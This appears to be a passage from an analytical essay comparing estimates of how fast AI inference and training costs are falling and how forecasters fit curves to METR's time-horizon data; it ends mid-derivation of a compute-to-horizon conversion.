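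*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into tiers and fits a separate time trend to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, while the flagship tier showed almost no trend. However, the tiers don't hold quality constant, because Du defines them partly by price. The economy tier contains models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves into it. The middle tier is meant to cover $0.50 to $5, but its fitted curve starts at about $61, and Du's example of its decline starts with GPT-4 at $30. These halving times describe how companies priced their product ranges and probably aren't useful as rates of technical progress.

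### The estimates in one unit

Converting the estimates to natural logarithms makes them comparable with one another and with Farmer and Lafond's drifts. A price that falls by a factor of F each year has a drift of −ln F and halves every 0.693 / ln F years.

| Estimate | What it follows | Drift per year | Change per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest milestone | Cheapest token at a fixed score | −6.80 | 900-fold fall | 1.2 months |
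| Roodman | Cheapest route to a fixed score | −2.56 | 13-fold fall | 3.2 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest milestone | Cheapest token at a fixed score | −2.20 | 9-fold fall | 3.8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a fixed score | −1.61 to −2.30 | 5- to 10-fold fall | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Du, economy tier | Tokens in one price band | −0.63 | 1.9-fold fall | 13 months |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listed tokens, adjusted for quality | −0.51 | 1.7-fold fall | 16 months |
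| Zhu, matched models | Each model's own price | −0.07 | 1.07-fold fall | 10 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best models | Cost of running the record-holder | +1.10 to +2.89 | 3- to 18-fold rise | Doubles in 2.9 to 7.6 months |

The fastest decline is almost a hundred times as fast as the slowest, even when the rates are compared in logarithms. These estimates mostly measure different quantities, because a customer who keeps using the same model, one who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, and one who always buys the best model would each see a different price trend.

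The fourth and last rows are compatible for this reason. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price falls tenfold while the next improvement in performance requires 100 times as much computation. The best result then costs ten times as much as before, even though the old result costs a tenth as much. The 3- to 18-fold range is rough because it is based on only five to seven record-holding models per benchmark.

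Higher spending also explains part of the rise in benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of the best-value models rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 a year when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed. On AIME, a mathematics benchmark, the figures were 2.6 and 2.2, so most of the progress on that test did not depend on spending more per question.

### Why the rates differ

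One reason is that costs fall faster for newer capabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that in Epoch AI's 2026 study, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by about 66% a quarter when that level was new and by 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' data show the same pattern. The cost of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

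A forecaster who extends the initial rate will therefore predict far too large a fall. If the logarithmic rate declined evenly over the two years, the cost would drop about 350-fold, whereas extending the first quarter's rate gives a drop of about 5,600-fold. An average of 13-fold a year combines new and old capabilities, so it may not match the rate for either.

Falling profit margins could produce this pattern. Suppose a company sells a new model for ten times what it costs to run, and running costs fall threefold a year. If competition removes the whole markup in the first year, the price falls 30-fold that year and only threefold the next. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues make the general point in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* that price cuts from competition end once the price reaches the competitive level, while technical progress can continue.

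To remove the effect of profit margins, *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, looks separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same model, so its price should be close to the cost of providing it. The cost of the best-value open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which the paper attributes to better algorithms, a category that includes training data and model design. Epoch AI's newer estimate of hardware progress, 1.49-fold a year, would give 3.1-fold for both, so the choice of hardware estimate doesn't change the result much.

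The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best-value ones, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond shrank to 1.2-fold, with an uncertainty interval that included a rise. They suggest that developers optimize many models for speed or other abilities, so a model can be poor value on one benchmark without being inefficient.

Du also finds evidence of large margins. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost $0.55 per million input tokens at its release in early 2025, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du argues that no company could profitably charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was not selling at a loss to win customers. Du also attributes nearly all of the fall in token prices to software and design, but that figure is what remains after accounting for other factors, so it would include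 any effect of shrinking margins.

Even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell slowly, so following the cheapest model does not by itself explain why Zhu's rate is so much lower than the others. Among models above the January 2025 median in capability, the lowest price per token fell by only 0.46 a year, or about 1.6-fold. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84, or 2.3-fold. The set of models and the period seem to matter a great deal. For the 56 models with usage data in 2025, a similar hedonic index fell by 1.94 a year, or about sevenfold, and by 3.07, or about 21-fold, when Zhu gave more weight to heavily used models.

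Listed prices may also differ from what customers pay. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and providers charge less for work that can wait. If these discounts grew, actual prices fell faster than any of the estimates suggest.

### How the scale problem returns

A hedonic index measures price in dollars but quality on a capability scale, so the index depends on how that scale is spaced. The table shows an invented market with two models on sale in January and two in December. Both capability scales rank the four models in the same order.

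| Model | On sale | Price | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | December | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | January | $4 | 2 | 4 |
| D | December | $4 | 3 | 5 |

On the first scale, the price quadruples over two points of capability in both months, so each point doubles it. December's models are one point better than January's at the same prices, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. On the second scale, the price quadruples over four points, so each point adds only 41%. December's models are still one point better at the same prices, but the quality-adjusted price has fallen by only 29%, even though the models' prices and rankings are the same on both scales.

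Both results would have been the same with a different zero or unit on either scale, so a hedonic index needs an interval scale but not a true zero.

Zhu found the same effect in the real data. Ten older benchmarks, called anchors, link the early and late parts of the capability scale. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, which could mean that some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the model rankings (rank correlation 0.998), but it changed the estimated rate at which prices fell. The table shows the result for three ways of handling errors in the capability scores.

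| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible scores (Zhu's planned method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Scores pulled toward the average for their release date | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Scores taken at face value | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Taking scores at face value reduces the measured price decline from 59% a year to 32%. As in the invented market, the average gain in capability hardly changed, but the extra price buyers paid per unit of capability halved. Under Zhu's planned method, the difference between the two columns is small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for the effect comes mainly from the other two treatments.

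Removing the six benchmarks shows that agreement on rankings is a poor test of a capability index, because two indices could rank models almost identically and still imply price trends that differ by a factor of two. The removal does not show that the benchmarks are contaminated, since models from different years may differ on them for other reasons.

Methods based on a single benchmark score don't need this spacing, but contamination can affect them more directly. If a small, cheap model has trained on a benchmark's questions, it can reach the chosen score without matching the original model's ability, and the price of that ability then appears to fall sharply. Phi 4 had a large influence on the 900-fold figure, which suggests that one contaminated model could distort an estimate considerably, though nothing in the price data indicates that Phi 4 was contaminated.

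### Comparing AI with past technologies

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices is four times faster than the fall for DNA sequencing, six times faster than for computing, 18 times faster than for lithium batteries and 54 times faster than for electricity. These multiples seem to compare logarithmic rates. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, the report's battery prices fell a hundredfold from 1991 to 2024. That is a drift of −0.14 a year in the natural log of price, and AI's −2.56 is 18 times that.

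The periods are very different, however. The AI data start in 2023, and Tom's Hardware notes that Epoch AI extrapolated the earlier part of its AI curve. AI is a young technology, so progress over these three years may be unusually fast. A fairer comparison would use the fastest three years of DNA sequencing or computing, not averages over decades.

Whether the fall in AI prices is unprecedented or resembles the price decline of an earlier fast-improving technology also depends on the method as much as on the prices. Zhu's hedonic drift of −0.51 is almost the same as the −0.50 that Farmer and Lafond found for transistors, while Roodman's estimate is three times their −0.84 for DNA sequencing. Older series have the same problem to some extent. Zhu cites Byrne and colleagues (2018), who found that an official matched-model index for microprocessors understated how fast quality-adjusted prices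 were falling.

Historical forecast errors are harder to apply to the faster estimates. Farmer and Lafond's line relating speed to volatility gives a volatility of 0.41 for Zhu's drift, which is well within the range of their data. For Roodman's drift it gives 1.97, which would make even a one-year forecast uncertain by a factor of about seven. No technology in their data improved nearly that fast, so the line is a poor guide at that speed.

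A series that tracks the lowest price so far leaves out reversals, as Triulzi and Magee's performance records do. Gundlach and colleagues removed price increases that occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model, since these do not reflect changes in technical efficiency. This is sensible for measuring progress, but it makes the series smoother than the prices a customer would face.

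### The training cost of a fixed capability

Training costs follow the same two trends as the costs of running a model. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of training a model to a level that others have already reached falls, because cheaper chips lower the price of each operation and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. The yearly factors for these two effects multiply to give the total decline, so their logarithms add.

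Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The usual estimate for algorithmic progress is roughly threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues note in their work on running costs. Together, these rates imply that training costs fall 4.5-fold a year, a drift of −1.50.

The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher estimate. It measures catch-up progress, the fall in the computing power that later developers need to match an existing capability. The post's method gives a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year, although its author's overall estimate is about 20-fold. A reader objected that such varied results showed the method was unreliable. The author replied that they showed only that nobody should be confident in a particular number.

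The table applies these rates, together with cheaper chips, to a model that costs $100 million to train today.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Fall in training cost per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | $22 million | $5 million |
| 16-fold | 24-fold | $4.2 million | $176,000 |
| 20-fold | 30-fold | $3.4 million | $113,000 |
| 60-fold | 89-fold | $1.1 million | $12,500 |

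After two years, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of 400. At the lowest rate, only well-funded companies could afford to copy today's capability by then, while at the highest rate a hobbyist could.

Part of the gap may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The small model's training cost then excludes the cost of the larger model. Distillation makes catching up much cheaper, but it doesn't help a developer at the frontier, who has no better model to imitate. Catch-up progress can therefore be faster than progress at the frontier. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in general use, so a distilled model that matches another model's score may still be less capable.

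Comparing the costs of training two models without holding capability constant is even less informative. Du contrasts GPT-4.5, at an estimated $340 million, with DeepSeek-V3, at $5.4 million, and attributes the 63-fold gap to DeepSeek's more efficient design. But GPT-4.5 used 115 times as much computation, and the comparison doesn't establish that the two models were equally capable. GPT-4.5 presumably cost more partly because it was a better model.

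An experience curve for training has the same weakness as one for tokens. If cumulative training compute grew fivefold a year, a 4.5-fold yearly fall in cost would imply a learning rate of 48%, and a 30-fold fall would imply 77%. Both figures only restate the time trend. Compute also may not be the right measure of experience, because researchers may learn more from many small experiments than from one large training run.

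Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for example by training a small model on far more data than usual. A falling price per task can therefore partly reflect higher spending on training, and a forecaster who tracks only one of the two costs may mistake a shift between them for progress.

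## Choosing a curve for a short series

Farmer and Lafond had 79 years of milk prices, but the time-horizon series runs only from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. By then, the task suite METR introduced in January 2026 had covered only 11 record-setting models. With so few points, a forecast depends heavily on the starting year and the shape of the curve the forecaster fits.

### The starting date

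In January 2026, METR calculated the doubling time of the 50% horizon from three starting dates. The last two columns of the table project each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which then had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. A month of work here means 167 hours.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 | Time from Opus 4.5 to a one-month horizon |
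|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 255 hours | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 1,610 hours | 1.2 years |

The first row combines two task suites because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and instead used those models' estimates from the old suite. But the old suite alone shows the same pattern, with doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days.

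A shorter window makes the slope much less certain. For evenly spaced releases, the standard error of the slope is roughly proportional to 1/(L√n), where L is the length of the window and n is the number of releases. Halving both L and n makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large. If seven releases over two years are each typically mismeasured by a factor of 1.5, the standard error is about 0.33 doublings a year. A doubling time of 88.6 days is 4.1 doublings a year, so the range within two standard errors is about 76 to 106 days.

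Independent errors of that size could not turn the long-run rate of 1.9 doublings a year into 4.1. But the calculation assumes that the forecaster chose the window before seeing the data. Someone who tries several starting dates and keeps the one with the steepest line will find speed-ups too often. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out that METR's first suggestion of faster growth in 2024 relied on only six data points.

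The starting date affects the estimated doubling time more than many details of the measurement do. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but moving the start from 2019 to 2024 shortens it by 55%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted METR's harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

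In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes facing this choice when making a forecast. In mid-January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extrapolating with the doubling time from 2024 onwards would have given nearly 90 hours.

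Five weeks after the forecast, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and for that gap the three doubling times predict horizons of 6.5, 7.5 and 9.1 hours. All three are below the new estimate but within its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The result was a reason to expect faster growth, but it could not show which window was right. Another forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, finds the same problem among older models. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better.

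### A sigmoid fitted in minutes

The growth rate rises as the starting date moves later, which suggests that the points curve upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that the same series might be about to flatten. They took METR's estimates for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a logistic curve:

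horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The fitted curve reached its inflection point, where it stopped steepening, on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error was 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes, respectively.

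Those errors are in raw minutes, so the latest models have almost all the influence. The table, which uses METR's estimates from its original suite, shows what happens if a curve predicts half of each model's horizon.

| Model | Horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 7 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 784 | 0.48 |
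| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 minutes | 7,482 | 0.48 |

The same percentage error counts about 1,000 times as much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as for GPT-4. Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would add only 29 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 10% would add 299. A curve fitted this way can therefore fit the first four years poorly and follow the last few points closely.

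Logarithms suit this series better because its measurement errors are roughly proportional to the values measured. METR's 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The second interval is more than 40 times as wide in minutes, but the upper end is four or five times the lower end in both. Ordinary least squares works best when every point is about equally reliable, which is approximately true here only in logarithms.

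The comparison also favours the sigmoid because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms, while Ge and colleagues judged it by a different standard. They acknowledge that this is unfair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

Still, growth across the 15 models did show a hint of slowing. On a logistic curve, the growth rate is r(1 − h/γ), where r is the initial rate and h is the current horizon. When h reaches half of γ, at the inflection point, the growth rate has halved and the doubling time has doubled. In METR's original estimates, the horizon doubled every 152 days between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o3 in April 2025, then every 247 days between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

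The slowdown disappears if one more model, Claude Opus 4.5, is included. It came out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a time horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original suite. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 is 137 days. METR added Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, but it is not among the 15 models.

### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for growth to slow. Their second model treats the horizon as the product of two technologies:

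horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents the underlying language model, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. If each follows its own sigmoid, reasoning could have kept the total growing after the base stopped improving quickly. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, four months after the paper appeared. Continued growth after that would need another new technology.

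They prove a general version of this argument for a product of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. With two components, the combined growth rate starts at twice one component's initial rate, drops to about that initial rate after the first inflection, and approaches 0 after the second. This simplified version cannot reproduce the faster growth since 2024 because its growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can, because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

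The two-component model had a mean squared error of 203.7, lower than that of METR's exponential, but it has more adjustable parameters. A version that replaces both sigmoids with exponentials had an error of 2,874.7, higher than METR's. These errors are a poor basis for comparing the curves. If γ₂ is zero, the second version becomes a single exponential, so it could not fit the data worse than METR's curve if both were fitted by the same criterion. Its error was higher because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the agents' successes and failures on individual tasks, then scored it on minutes.

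Ge and colleagues claim less than their results might suggest. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one. The version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in its abstract they also disclaim a rigorous forecast and call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

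### What the next measurements showed

New estimates soon exceeded the fitted sigmoid's ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this fit put around June 2025. METR's original estimates for models released around then were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. Later in February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, was well above that ceiling. In May, METR added Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, but that raised GPT-5's estimate by only 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, far too little to explain the difference.

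These results rule out a ceiling near three hours. They don't rule out a sigmoid with a higher ceiling, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is nearly exponential. Small differences in early data can therefore produce very different ceilings, which is METR's stated reason for not fitting a sigmoid. For example, if a horizon were 10 minutes in the first year and 30 in the second, the third year's reading would set the ceiling, because three equally spaced readings determine a logistic curve exactly.

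| Third reading | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 210 minutes |
| 80 minutes | 330 minutes |
| 85 minutes | 690 minutes |
| 90 minutes | none (exact exponential) |

The readings differ by at most 20%, but METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. A ceiling estimated from data like these mostly reflects measurement error.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the February sigmoid among forecasts that leveled off too early. The others are United Nations projections of birth rates in countries where they were falling, and official projections of solar installations, which repeatedly showed growth about to slow. The list is a useful warning but not a fair sample, because it leaves out correct predictions of a slowdown. The essay also includes the airspeed record, for which a prediction of a slowdown in the 1970s would have been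 right.

### Four curves through the same points

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared several curve shapes within one statistical model. Moss fitted the agents' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend together, rather than estimating each horizon before drawing a line through the estimates. The model allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. The data came from METR's newer suite and ended with GPT-5.2, so they don't include Opus 4.6.

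Four trends in ability fitted almost equally well: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a saturating S-curve. The table gives the average predicted date for reaching each threshold at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
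| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, and their intervals overlap. They reach a 125-year horizon 31 months apart. That threshold matters because some forecasters use it to mark full automation of programming. As Moss says, the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human completion times as exactly known.

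Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The data barely changed the initial assumption about that date, so any estimate of it would mainly reflect what the forecaster believed beforehand.

A METR researcher replied that the earlier data, back to 2019, would probably favour the straight line or a slightly faster power law. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in fit, but the data now had a visible kink that no single smooth trend fitted well. Moss had not tried a line with a break in it.

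The required reliability can change the dates even more than the choice of curve does. At 80% success, the straight line reaches a one-month horizon in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty for its length, but in October 2030 for a task picked at random. The second date is later because a few very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's, while Moss's horizons for randomly picked tasks were far below METR's. The statistician thought the gap came from tasks whose lengths METR had estimated without timing anyone, which Moss's model counts as extra variation in difficulty.

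Moss compared the curves by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. This guards against fitting noise, but the prediction can use results from later models, which a forecaster never has. A curve can therefore do well on this test and still extrapolate badly.

### Testing curves on later data

Expanding-window validation, a form of hindcasting, is closer to real forecasting because each forecast uses only earlier data. In the invented example below, a capability doubles once per half-year up to the fourth reading and twice per half-year after that, so the readings, counted in doublings, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. One method fits a line to all the readings so far, and the other uses only the last three.

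| Readings available | Next value | Forecast from all readings | Forecast from last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 9 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

The three-reading method does better because it adapts faster, but neither method predicted the change. With noisier data and no such change, the other method would probably do better, because each error shifts a line fitted to only three readings.

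In its April 2026 study *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI used this kind of test to compare eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It applied them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. It scored the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

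Frequent releases can look like fast progress. If a company splits one large improvement across five releases, a chart of releases gains four extra points during that period, all of which influence the fit. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test with one value for each day, filling the gaps between record-setting models with straight lines, and again with only major numbered releases. The broad conclusions stayed the same both times.

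On the first three measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than accelerating curves. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose about two to three times as fast. Several smooth accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study supports an acceleration more strongly than any particular growth rate.

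WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that a single straight line predicted best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and developers have trained their models intensively. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a modest change.

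Expanding windows stop later data from influencing the fitted slopes, but later data can still influence which curves an analyst tries. By April 2026, analysts knew that reasoning models had been important. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to try a two-line curve, and the curves then available would have missed the change, as both methods did in the invented example. The two-line description is therefore better evidence about what happened in 2024 than about how well anyone could have forecast it.

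### A step or a steeper slope

The same difficulty arose again in late 2026. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's finding that progress on the benchmark index Anthropic uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The choice of curve depends partly on which models are included. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a November 2026 blog post, results from the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7. Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 and made a single jump look less likely.

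A single fast year can fit either a one-off step or a change in slope, but the two lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19 in one year. It should gain 20 points over the next two years if the extra nine were a one-off step, and 38 if the slope has changed.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this. METR's time horizon can't settle the question either, because estimates above 16 hours are still unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure"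 in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Whether the tests created the 2024 bend

Lewis suspects that the tests themselves produced some of the 2024 acceleration, partly because benchmark designers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at about the time reasoning models appeared. The newer tests separate models more sharply. Their ECI slopes average about 1.5 times those of tests from before 2024, or about 2 times without a setting in the ECI's software that holds the slopes down. The same improvement can therefore look larger on the newer tests.

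METR's suite has a similar join between its single-step tasks, about a quarter of the total, and its longer ones. If an agent's reliability on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its score on single-step tasks rises by one percentage point, but its score on 50-step tasks rises from 36% to 61%. The gain in log-odds is about 1.4 times as large on the 50-step tasks. Lewis notes that progress on METR's suite sped up around the time models had mastered the short tasks and their scores began to depend on the long ones.

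If this is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm an acceleration, because both switched to sharper tests at about the same time. But sharper tests would explain only the lower end of the speedup Epoch AI found. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others, and the extra sharpness would account for a factor of 1.5 to 2 even if all of it became false progress.

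The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in task difficulty, between about 2 and 30 minutes, is another possible distortion. The best models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, so horizons could have grown quickly in 2024 without unusual progress. If so, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. By METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon doubled about every 117 days from GPT-4's November 2023 version to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 60-minute horizon, and about every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5. Each doubling time is calculated from two noisy estimates, but they show no sign of the expected slowdown.

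Epoch AI and Lewis both cite WeirdML, but it can't show which of their explanations is right. Its slope is gentle and it isn't a main target of recent training, so both explanations predict a straight line. Testing them against each other requires cases where their predictions differ.

| Type of test | If training sped up progress in targeted fields | If sharper tests created the bend |
|---|---|---|
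| Gentle slope, targeted field | Bends upwards | Stays straight |
| Steep slope, untargeted field | Stays straight | Bends upwards |
| Gentle slope, untargeted field (WeirdML) | Stays straight | Stays straight |
| Steep slope, targeted field | Bends upwards | Bends upwards |

A researcher could look for the first type among mathematics and programming benchmarks from before 2024 that are hard enough that recent models don't score near 100%. The researcher would need scores on the same tests for models from both sides of the bend. Lewis thinks the bend is smaller in Epoch AI's mathematics index, which includes one older and less sharp benchmark, than in the ECI. That would fit the artefact explanation, but Lewis admits that the theory's prediction may have influenced this judgement.

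An easier check is to recalculate the ECI using only tests with similar slopes. If the bend disappeared, the choice of tests would be the likely cause. If it stayed about the same size, the objection would be much weaker. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to treat the acceleration as probably real in mathematics and programming, though its size is uncertain and its extent in other fields is unknown.

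### Working with several curves

A forecaster should fit the curve in the units of the forecast, because the units determine which errors matter. Someone asking when the horizon will reach one month should fit the logarithm of the horizon. An error of a factor of two then moves the date by one doubling time, wherever on the curve it occurs. Cotra's percentiles are also about evenly spaced on a log scale, since 15 and 40 hours are both about a factor of 1.6 from the median of 24. Someone who needs a forecast in minutes can still fit the logarithm and convert at the end, which keeps the newest two or three models from determining the result.

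A test on unseen data should leave out whole groups of related observations. When METR compared ways of estimating horizons, it left out entire families of similar tasks, because the answer to one task can reveal the answer to another. A statistical model that gave every AI the same slope made the best predictions, although separate slopes can always match the existing data at least as closely. A test of a trend over time should similarly leave out a whole generation of AI models, because predicting one release from another a few weeks earlier is too easy.

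Reporting each curve's result separately is more informative than averaging their dates. A saturating curve may never reach the threshold, in which case it has no date to average. The probabilities of reaching the threshold can still be averaged. If a forecaster gives equal weight to Moss's four curves, one of which gives almost no chance of ever reaching a one-month horizon, the combined chance can't be much above 75%, however early the other three reach it. The weights are a judgement, because the data hardly favour one curve over another, and a reader who disagrees with them needs the separate results to recalculate.

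A chart with 20 AI model releases has fewer than 20 independent observations of the trend. Two models released by the same company a few months apart share most of their training methods, and METR tests them on the same tasks. METR already corrects for similarity among its tasks by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. No one has established the right discount for related AI models. There are even fewer independent observations of changes in the trend, because the 2024 bends in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all reflect the same event, the arrival of reasoning models.

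## Choosing between capability trends and compute trends

After choosing a type of curve, a forecaster still has to decide whether to extend a capability measure, such as the time horizon, or to extend the computing power behind it and convert the result into capability.

Compute has a physical unit, and its growth depends on chips, electricity and money, all of which analysts can study. But most people care more about what a 2030 model will be able to do than how many operations it will take to train. Capability trends are more relevant to that question, but a trend alone doesn't show whether it only reflects spending that can't keep growing.

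Choosing between a capability trend and a compute trend makes little difference while compute grows at its usual rate. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so any capability trend from those years already includes the effect of that growth.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a rule for converting one kind of growth into the other. Their first step makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

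horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A measures how efficiently the algorithms use it, so doubling either has the same effect. If the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, F must be a power law, in which the horizon is proportional to (A × C)^γ. The growth rate of the horizon is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C. (Growth rates here are yearly changes in the natural logarithm.)

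The second step explains where better algorithms come from:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ is how much running more experiments helps, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio rises when algorithms improve too slowly to keep up with experiments, which speeds up progress, and falls when they improve too quickly, which slows it. A's growth rate therefore settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues say this takes only months at current growth rates.

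The last step assumes that training and experiments each take a constant share of all research and development (R&D) compute. Both then grow at the same rate, which gives:
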